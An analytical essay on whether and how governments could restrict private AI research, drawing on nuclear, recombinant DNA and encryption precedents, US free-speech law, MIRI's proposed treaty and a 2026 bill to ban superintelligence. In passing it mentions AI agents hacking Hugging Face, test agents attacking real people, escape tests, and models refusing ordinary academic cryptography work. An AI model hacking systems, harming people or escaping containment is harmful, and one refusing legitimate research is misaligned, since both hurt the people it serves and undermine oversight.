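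In 1954 Congress, which wanted a civilian nuclear industry, passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let companies own and run reactors under licence. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. Companies could get access to the restricted data they needed for civilian work, but information about weapons design was still secret from the moment it was created. In the early 1970s KMS, a small Michigan company, wanted to start fusion reactions with lasers, an idea that overlapped with secret weapons research. The Atomic Energy Commission let KMS go ahead at its own expense, under an agreement that allowed officials to classify the results. KMS reported its first success in 1974.

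The two Acts show that a government can control a dangerous field without forbidding research if the field depends on something scarce. People could think about reactors freely, but they needed the Commission's material to build one.

AI chips are the nearest equivalent, but the US government already owned the nuclear industry in 1946, having paid for the bomb project and its plants. To get the same monopoly over AI, it would have to take chips and models from private companies, and the Constitution requires compensation for property taken for public use. Secrecy would also be harder to impose on AI. Few people outside the weapons programme needed to know how to build a bomb, whereas thousands of companies use published AI methods. Prosecutions are rare even over restricted nuclear data, partly because a trial might reveal more secrets, according to Mark and Scher.

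### Recombinant DNA: rules attached to grants

In 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared creating a dangerous microbe by accident. In June 1976, after a conference at Asilomar in California, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that required stricter containment for riskier experiments and prohibited a few, such as cloning the genes for powerful toxins.

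The guidelines bound only institutions that took federal research money. The usual penalty was the loss of a grant. Martin Cline, a Californian doctor, was penalised this way in 1981 for putting recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without approval. Companies without grants could ignore the rules, but they generally followed them, and many sent the NIH their plans for large-scale production. They had some reason to comply, since several members of Congress wanted to make the guidelines compulsory for everyone, though their bills failed.

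Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than Congress. Harvard was planning a new laboratory there, and in July 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments while a board of residents, most of them not scientists, investigated. The board recommended letting the research continue with extra safeguards. In February 1977 the city made the federal guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies, and banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment. The rules evidently didn't drive the industry away. The biotechnology company Biogen opened there a few years later, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres for biotechnology.

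The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than Berg's group had feared. It could do so quickly because the guidelines were conditions on grants rather than a statute.

Conditions on grants would have much less effect on AI. Companies build nearly all the leading models, so almost nobody at the frontier has a federal research grant to lose. Conditions on government contracts would have more effect, though a company could give up the contracts. California is a little like Cambridge, since several leading developers are based there, but they can train models in any state with enough electricity.

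The biologists also asked for the pause themselves, at a time when they had few products to sell. A good safety record later justified relaxing the rules, but such a record is harder to build for AI. Each new frontier model can do things its predecessor couldn't, whereas *E. coli* changed little between 1976 and 1980.

### Cryptography: is code speech?

American law already lets the government order that some private research be kept secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can stop an inventor from publishing the contents of a patent application. In 1978 it used this power against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, but withdrew the order after protests. In the early 1980s some cryptographers voluntarily agreed to send papers to the National Security Agency (NSA) before publication, and civilian cryptography still flourished.

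The government also classed encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Posting it online could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption system called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued.

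Bernstein argued that the rule was a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication, and that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 1996 a district court accepted that source code is speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one and found the licensing rules unconstitutional. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* never became binding precedent.

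Two other appeals courts held in 2000 and 2001 that source code is speech, but that judges may also consider what the program does. One of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

Mark and Scher apply this reasoning to AI. Engineers write training algorithms in ordinary programming languages, discuss them and teach them, much as Bernstein did with Snuffle, so the First Amendment probably protects those algorithms, though perhaps less strongly in a company than in a university. Aaron Scher also worked on the draft treaty with the 10²⁴ FLOP ban, so he is sympathetic to strict rules.

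Model weights are different because they are instructions to a machine, and people don't discuss them individually. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP got around export rules by printing its source code as a book, which volunteers abroad scanned. Printing the 72 billion weights of Covenant-72B at a thousand per page would take 72 million pages, and a reader would learn almost nothing from them.

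The Ninth Circuit panel expressed no opinion about object code, the machine-readable form of a program, because Bernstein's case did not involve any. Mark and Scher, who compare weights to object code, write that the court declined to protect it. Their conclusion may still be right, but it has less legal authority behind it than they suggest.

Other lawyers are divided. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, also treats weights mainly as instructions for a machine. Another article in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and recommends that any licensing law include free-speech protections either way. That seems prudent, because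 researchers who study how models work learn from their weights, and a court might find that publishing weights for study is partly expressive.

Restricting a model also affects the people who would have used it. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that someone produces with a model as that person's speech, even if the model garbles the intended message. They add that the First Amendment protects listeners, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the narrower view that a chatbot's answers are hard to understand as one human communicating with another, though some AI laws could still be unconstitutional.

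### Why a release licence is easier to defend than secrecy

If models are speech, a licence to release them is what Mark and Scher call an administrative prior restraint. Cities impose such restraints when they require permits for parades, for example. Courts accept them if the law provides certain safeguards:

- It sets clear standards for granting or refusing permission.
- Officials must decide promptly.
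- The applicant can challenge the decision in court.
- The government has to justify a refusal.

A strict licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, so it conflicts with the last safeguard, which could reduce the licence to a power to block. Few judges would call a ten-month review, like the one for drugs, prompt. These problems would disappear if courts decided that weights are not speech, but Congress can't count on that when it writes the law.

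The safeguards may be unnecessary if a rule is "content-neutral", meaning that it restricts the time, place or manner of speech whatever its subject. Requiring a test of whether a model tries to escape from its machine looks like a rule about conduct, while requiring a test of whether it gives instructions for a biological weapon looks more like a rule about content. For a rule about content, the government would need a compelling reason and could restrict little more speech than necessary.

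Mark and Scher think that national security could be such a reason. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful conflict resolution, because any support could free up resources for violence. Releasing a dangerous open-weight model might similarly give terrorists skills they lacked. But a licence that required models to avoid discussing Tiananmen Square, as DeepSeek-R1 does, would be censorship.

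Making research secret is much harder to defend because it forbids publication. Courts presume that such a ban, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that disclosure would have to "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and this wording has become the usual test.

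According to Mark and Scher, only one court has directly addressed information that is legally secret from the moment it is created. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the explanation together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article, reasoning that free speech is worthless to people killed in a nuclear war. During the appeal, another newspaper published a letter containing similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

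Few AI papers would meet Stewart's test. If a researcher published a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual compute, someone would still have to read the paper, obtain the chips, train the model and misuse it before anyone was hurt. The harm could be enormous, but it would be neither direct nor certain. In September 2025 Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had demonstrated that AI could be destructive in the way the bomb was. The hacks of 2026 don't change this much, because their damage was recoverable. Barnett suggests that a long pause would need restrictions on research into general capabilities. In the United States, those restrictions would therefore face a serious legal obstacle, at least if they covered publication.

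Compute caps are easier to defend under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher argue that the amendment does not cover hardware and that a cap applies whatever the research is about. The same reasoning would probably support requirements to keep a model offline.

### The need for an act of Congress

A rule that respects free speech still needs a legal basis. Under the "major questions" doctrine, a federal agency cannot make decisions of vast economic and political importance unless Congress has clearly authorised it to. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to limit how the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate power stations. Mark and Scher conclude that licensing frontier AI would require a new law, and Just Security's reading of President Trump's executive order is consistent with that conclusion.

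Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI even after Congress acts. They also recommend that the law specify what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. This matters because the government generally has to offer some kind of hearing before it takes away a right someone already has. A company that has applied for a licence has a weaker claim than one whose licence the government wants to revoke.

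The table sets out the argument step by step.

| Premise | Support | What no court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Source code that people write and discuss is speech | Three appeals-court decisions, one later withdrawn | The Supreme Court has not ruled on it |
| Training algorithms are speech, but weights are not | Comparison with source code and object code | Whether either half is true |
| A release licence with safeguards is constitutional | Supreme Court cases on other kinds of permit | Whether those cases apply to AI models |
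| Secrecy for research must meet the "direct, immediate, and irreparable" test | The Pentagon Papers and *Progressive* cases | Whether any AI research meets it |
| A licensing agency needs new powers from Congress | The major questions doctrine | Whether an existing law would be enough for frontier AI |

### The EU's exemption for research

European lawmakers exempted much private research from the AI Act. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". The Act exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It separately exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Both exemptions depend on the activity, so companies can use them as well as universities. New York's exemption, by contrast, covers only academic research at accredited institutions.

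A student can therefore train a language model, and a start-up can build and abandon prototypes, without sending the EU any documents. Other laws still apply, including those on hacking and personal data. The exemption for work before a product reaches the market doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, such as trying a recruitment system on actual job applicants.

The drawback is that regulators may learn very little about a company's most important work. Experiments take up most research compute, and many of them never lead directly to a product. The unreleased model that did most of the hacking of Hugging Face may also fall outside the Act.

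Exempting work before sale makes sense for a product that can hurt only its users, but less sense for a model that can break into other people's computers during a test. The EU could keep the exemption for ordinary research but end it once a very capable model can run code or use tools. Developers would then have to notify the AI Office and contain the model, but wouldn't need permission to continue the research.

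### The NSA's request on cryptography

In late 2026 the US government tried to restrict private AI research without any new law. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and the companies told the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been under way since the summer and that the administration asked the companies to pause this line of work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

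Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One source said Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei, however, found it unclear whether every company had complied.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods, and would add safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography (Anthropic, 2026). They did not announce a pause, and they warned that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

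Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering stricter rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) reports that the agency's legal authority is unclear.

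Congress has never passed an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for mathematics. If the NSA tried to forbid publication, it would have to show immediate damage, but the companies have said publicly that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". If it tried to forbid the research itself, a court would first have to decide whether searching for a proof with an AI model counts as speech. Export law is a partial alternative. It largely exempts research intended for publication, but the companies are keeping their findings secret. The government may therefore have more power to restrict what their foreign employees see.

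A request that a company is free to refuse is not a prior restraint. But in 1963 the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission had violated the First Amendment by sending book distributors informal warnings backed by the threat of prosecution. To win a similar case here, a plaintiff would have to show that the government had applied pressure. The companies seem unlikely to sue, since OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that the government is right to decide who sees such work and when. Outside researchers have more reason to sue, but they would have to prove that the government, not the company, was responsible for their loss of access.

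In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the cryptographer Grubbs (2026) describes colleagues whom AI models already refuse to help with ordinary academic work. Anthropic's new rules prohibit customers from using Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The company expects the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but admits that it may block some harmless mathematics. Grubbs fears that broad restrictions would slow efforts to fix the weaknesses that prompted them. Large companies could probably negotiate exceptions that start-ups and independent researchers could not.

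The argument for the restrictions is that defenders need time, because replacing encryption across the internet takes years and a published attack would help criminals and foreign spies immediately. But Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

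Temporarily delaying publication of a particular attack while defenders replace the affected system is much easier to justify than an open-ended limit on research. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, which suggests a possible time to review any delay. But Anthropic's new safeguards also cover research into attacks on that newer encryption. As the two companies point out in their joint statement, cryptographic systems become trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break them, so outside researchers need to be able to test the replacements before everyone depends on them.

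## Would only a ban on private research work?

A delay in publishing one attack on encryption affects a small group of mathematicians. Some people who fear advanced AI want far broader restrictions, because they expect rules on chips, training runs and releases to fail as long as anyone may do research. The case for a complete ban on private research has four premises:

1. Someone can make a dangerous advance in private, on hardware that nobody tracks.
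2. No regulator can tell dangerous research from harmless research beforehand.
3. Any rule short of a ban leaves researchers enough room to reach the danger.
4. One country's rules do not bind the others.

If all four are true, the argument goes, governments must ban private research everywhere or accept that regulation will fail.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, come closest to this position. Their colleagues Scher et al. included research limits in the draft treaty that contains the 10²⁴ FLOP cap. Both proposals would stop governments as well as companies, which makes more sense than banning private work alone. The premises give no reason to trust a state laboratory more than a private one, and test agents at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked real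 people.

### Untracked hardware

Finding an idea takes much less hardware than building a dangerous system with it. The transformer came out of research of ordinary size, yet it cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That equals about two years of normal progress. A university group could make the next such discovery, and regulators would have little warning. Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches other than deep learning might need so little compute that limits on chips would hardly matter.

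But somebody still has to train a model with the new idea. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that governments could easily find a dangerous concentration of chips, given the algorithms of August 2025. They think states could monitor every relevant data centre as long as training a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips. So the people who most want a research ban don't think this premise is true yet, but they expect better methods to make it true.

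Nobody knows how soon a few chips will be enough to train a dangerous model. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains vary widely, and some of the biggest gains may not help small training runs much. A forecast can still justify banning research early, because no government can withdraw a method once it is public. A ban would come too late if regulators waited until a few chips were enough.

### Sorting research beforehand

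The transformer's inventors were trying to improve machine translation. A reviewer looking for dangerous projects in 2017 would almost certainly have approved theirs.

Even when everyone can see that a discovery matters, they may disagree about whether to allow it. In the Plan A scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on "continual learning", which would let a model keep learning while in use. This would be very valuable but would weaken safety tests done before deployment, since the model could gain new abilities afterwards. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such a dispute between governments.

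The large number of researchers makes the problem worse. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 attendees. Suppose each attendee proposes one project a year and seven of the projects are dangerous. Reviewers who caught 90% of the dangerous projects and wrongly stopped 5% of the harmless ones would block about six dangerous projects and 3,500 harmless ones. They would still miss a dangerous project roughly every 17 months.

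The premise is therefore close to true for ideas but much weaker for experiments. An official can see how many chips an experiment needs, whether the model can run code and whether it has an internet connection. The recombinant DNA guidelines likewise base containment requirements on the type of experiment.

A research ban would still require somebody to decide which research to ban, unless it covered all of machine learning, including spam filters. No serious proposal goes that far.

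### What MIRI's treaty would forbid

Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly raise capabilities or cut the compute required
- decentralised training, and other methods for getting around the treaty's compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would class each restricted activity as "controlled" or "banned". Researchers could continue controlled work if they let officials monitor it. Countries would have to prevent people from doing, funding, supervising, teaching or publishing banned work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal if it didn't advance AI's general abilities. The body could change these boundaries later, and might restrict brain-inspired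 AI or other approaches that began to look dangerous.

Enforcement would focus on people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Someone who made a forbidden discovery by accident would report it through a secure channel.

Monitoring might be manageable if it covered only the most important researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could also pay these people to do other work. In the 1990s an international centre in Moscow funded civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists, partly to keep them from selling their skills. But perhaps a million people work at relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have basic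 technical knowledge of AI. Interviewing a few hundred experts is much less intrusive than watching all of these people, but the treaty would then depend on those few hundred remaining the critical ones.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They propose it anyway because capabilities come from both compute and algorithms, so limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. That is a good argument for some restriction on research if the compute cap has to last for decades, as they intend, but a much weaker one if the cap is meant to last two or three years.

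### Eight chips

Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, they point out that nine would cost at least $270,000, so few people would notice the limit. They accept that it would hold back some interesting projects, but think everyone would die if the limit were set too high.

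Their ceiling is eight chips, half the draft treaty's limit of 16. On the treaty's assumptions, eight chips would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴.

Eight chips is also less than a ten-thousandth of the 100,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares associate with a cutting-edge model. If efficiency tripled every year and small runs benefited fully, eight chips would match today's 100,000 in a little under nine years. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, that would take about four years. The low ceiling therefore makes most sense as a safeguard in case a research ban fails to stop efficiency from rising. A government that was confident in its research ban could allow much larger clusters.

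The research ban would make it illegal to publish certain work or perform certain experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that governments could use export controls to require a licence for publication, though American courts would probably treat this as a prior restraint. They support the ban but expect it only to slow research, conceding that it "wouldn't stop everyone". They think most scientists would obey the law and the rest would make slower progress without funding or respectable colleagues. This seems likely, since modern AI research depends heavily on large teams and shared results.

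### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 to ban a type of AI system and systems that might lead to it. They had announced the bill three weeks earlier, citing the Hugging Face hack, which involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

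The definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and the bill. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill as introduced covers any system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The change was an improvement, because current models already match people at a broad range of tasks.

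The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had issued clear rules. It would then become a licensing law for AI below superintelligence. Companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

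People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

The most controversial part covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason's opinion article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of the six listed. One is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Others include helping to design biological weapons, deceiving people and breaking into computers.

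The sponsors claimed in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research. By that account, the leading companies already have the kind of systems the sponsors want to ban. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research.

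This criticism is strong. Read literally, the ban on possession could cover a hobbyist who has downloaded an open-weight model that sometimes lies. Developers would also have trouble knowing whether they were about to break the law, since traits can appear unexpectedly during training. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, and the sponsors' summary expects the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Both statements suggest they don't want to prosecute everyone who uses a current model. Congress could make this explicit by exempting existing models and setting a measurable threshold for each trait.

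Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass Congress. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake" that would delay medical and scientific progress. In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, might attract Republicans. A narrower bill would leave most research alone, but it would need to define recursive self-improvement. According to Reason, the current bill uses the phrase once without defining it.

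### One laboratory for the world

Another idea is to let one international laboratory do the most dangerous research and forbid it everywhere else. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed one in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Its member governments would run it jointly and prohibit all other advanced AI development.

The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. The officials and scientists behind the plan doubted that inspections would be enough. They wanted an international authority to own the dangerous facilities and do its own research, partly because inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they inspected. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the plan failed.

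A single laboratory would help with the sorting problem, because its reviewers could see every experiment and outsiders would have a simple rule to follow. It would also remove the pressure to beat a competitor. But one theft could expose the most advanced work in the world, and whoever controlled the laboratory would have enormous power. The members would also have to agree where to put it and when it should stop.

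Scher and colleagues object that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and an international body wouldn't know either. They mention a cautious, globally monitored project as one possible condition for eventually lifting their restrictions. Starting with the restrictions seems better, because a joint laboratory shares control of research but doesn't by itself make it safe.

### Plan A: publish the research, keep the weights

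Weaker rules will probably fail to prevent superintelligence forever, but so will a ban that some people ignore. The claim that weaker rules leave "enough room to reach the danger" is much less convincing if they need only delay superintelligence while researchers work on safety.

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies keep training larger models under a shared limit on capabilities, and nearly all their code and experiments become public, though the weights stay secret. A company has less reason to race for a new method if its competitors will see it immediately, and outside scientists can point out dangers that the company missed or chose not to disclose.

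Publishing research openly also helps people who break the rules. The AI Futures Project's very rough guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed data centres and couldn't leave. It accepts the greater leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Scher and colleagues would instead ban publication of the most important methods. The disagreement is partly about time, because a published method does limited harm while governments control nearly all the chips, but a great deal when a few chips are enough to use it.

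Plan A is stricter about open weights. After 2030, the two governments would stop large companies from training new open-weight models, though nobody would search computers for old ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) credits open models with making new research possible and giving more people access to powerful tools. The ban would give up some of those benefits.

Scott Alexander argues in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the loss may be small. Recent open models cost more than $100 million to train, and companies may not give away models that cost $10 billion. Published methods would let any company with enough compute build an equivalent. By the plan's forecast, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035.

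But most people who use open weights don't have a quarter of the leader's compute. A university can study a downloaded model today, but it couldn't train its own from a published recipe. Alexander also worries that a government might adopt the ban on open weights but not the duty to publish research. That would concentrate power in the companies that already have the best models.

### China and everyone else

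China has had something close to a release licence since August 2023. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The official testing standard mostly covers the content a model produces, including threats to the state and discrimination. The 2023 rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so, like the EU's AI Act, they largely don't apply to private research.

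On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. Such standards could cover training and internal testing, which would fill the biggest gap in the 2023 rules, but they would still be much less restrictive than a cap or a research ban.

Scher and colleagues think that if an agreement bound only the United States and China, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want the two governments to bring in nearly every other country, using access to chips as a reward and sanctions as a penalty. If a country seemed to be building superintelligence anyway, members could go beyond sanctions and disrupt its work.

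The United States and China could probably make a limit on large training runs work. The United States has a lot of influence over the companies that design and make advanced chips, and most frontier developers are American or Chinese. A country outside the agreement would struggle to buy 100,000 chips, but not to obtain research papers or hire a few good scientists. A research ban therefore needs much wider participation than a compute cap.

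For now, even the two-country agreement looks distant. In September, the same week as President Xi's state visit to Washington, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Roll Call reported that Representative Ro Khanna asked for a more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". That would be easier to negotiate, and inspectors could gain experience before either country had to rely on them to verify a cap.

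### A ban has the same problems

The four premises count against a ban almost as much as against weaker rules. If nobody can track the hardware, officials can't see who is using it for forbidden research. They also don't know what to forbid if nobody can recognise dangerous research. And one country's ban, like its licences, doesn't bind other countries.

A ban on private research would reduce the number of people looking for better methods, so limits on compute would last longer. A broad ban would also be easier to apply than a rule that requires a judgement about each project. These are reasons to add research restrictions to other controls if the danger is grave enough. But even without a ban, licences, isolation and monitoring can prevent harm from models that need large data centres, which include all the frontier models so far.

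### Who would have to stop

The table compares a ban, a cap and a licence. The ban combines the treaty's research restrictions with the eight-chip ceiling. The cap forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the licence requires permission for them.

| Person or company | Research ban | Cap | Frontier licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with one gaming card, adapting a downloaded model | Can continue, but can't publish a major improvement in training methods | No effect | No effect |
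| Doctoral student testing a cheaper way to train general models on 64 university chips | Must change topic, and the university must register the chips | No effect | No effect |
| Start-up adapting other companies' models to read contracts | Can sell its product, but gets no better models to build on | Gets better models more slowly | May have to wait while its supplier gets approval |
| Leading laboratory | Can run existing models, but must stop most research on new ones | Can improve its methods but not train larger models | Must apply and wait |

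The doctoral student would lose the most under a ban relative to the danger they pose. Their supervisor could no longer advise them on the project, and they couldn't publish their existing results. But if their method did cut training costs tenfold, it would be what the ban's supporters want to stop. Exempting students would defeat the ban's purpose, so a fair government would have to pay for them to start again on another subject.

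The start-up could get into trouble by accident. An engineer trying to make a contract reader cheaper might find a technique that works on every large model. Under the treaty, the company would have to report the discovery and keep it secret, even from customers who wanted to know why the product had improved. Small companies would need the authorities to tell them quickly what they could still use.

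A ban on private research would end the work that justifies most of the leading laboratory's spending on chips and staff. The laboratory might survive by selling access to its existing models, at least until competitors with similar models drove the price down. A licence would mostly delay it. A compute cap could even help it for a while, since it already has the best methods and its competitors could no longer overtake it by buying more chips.
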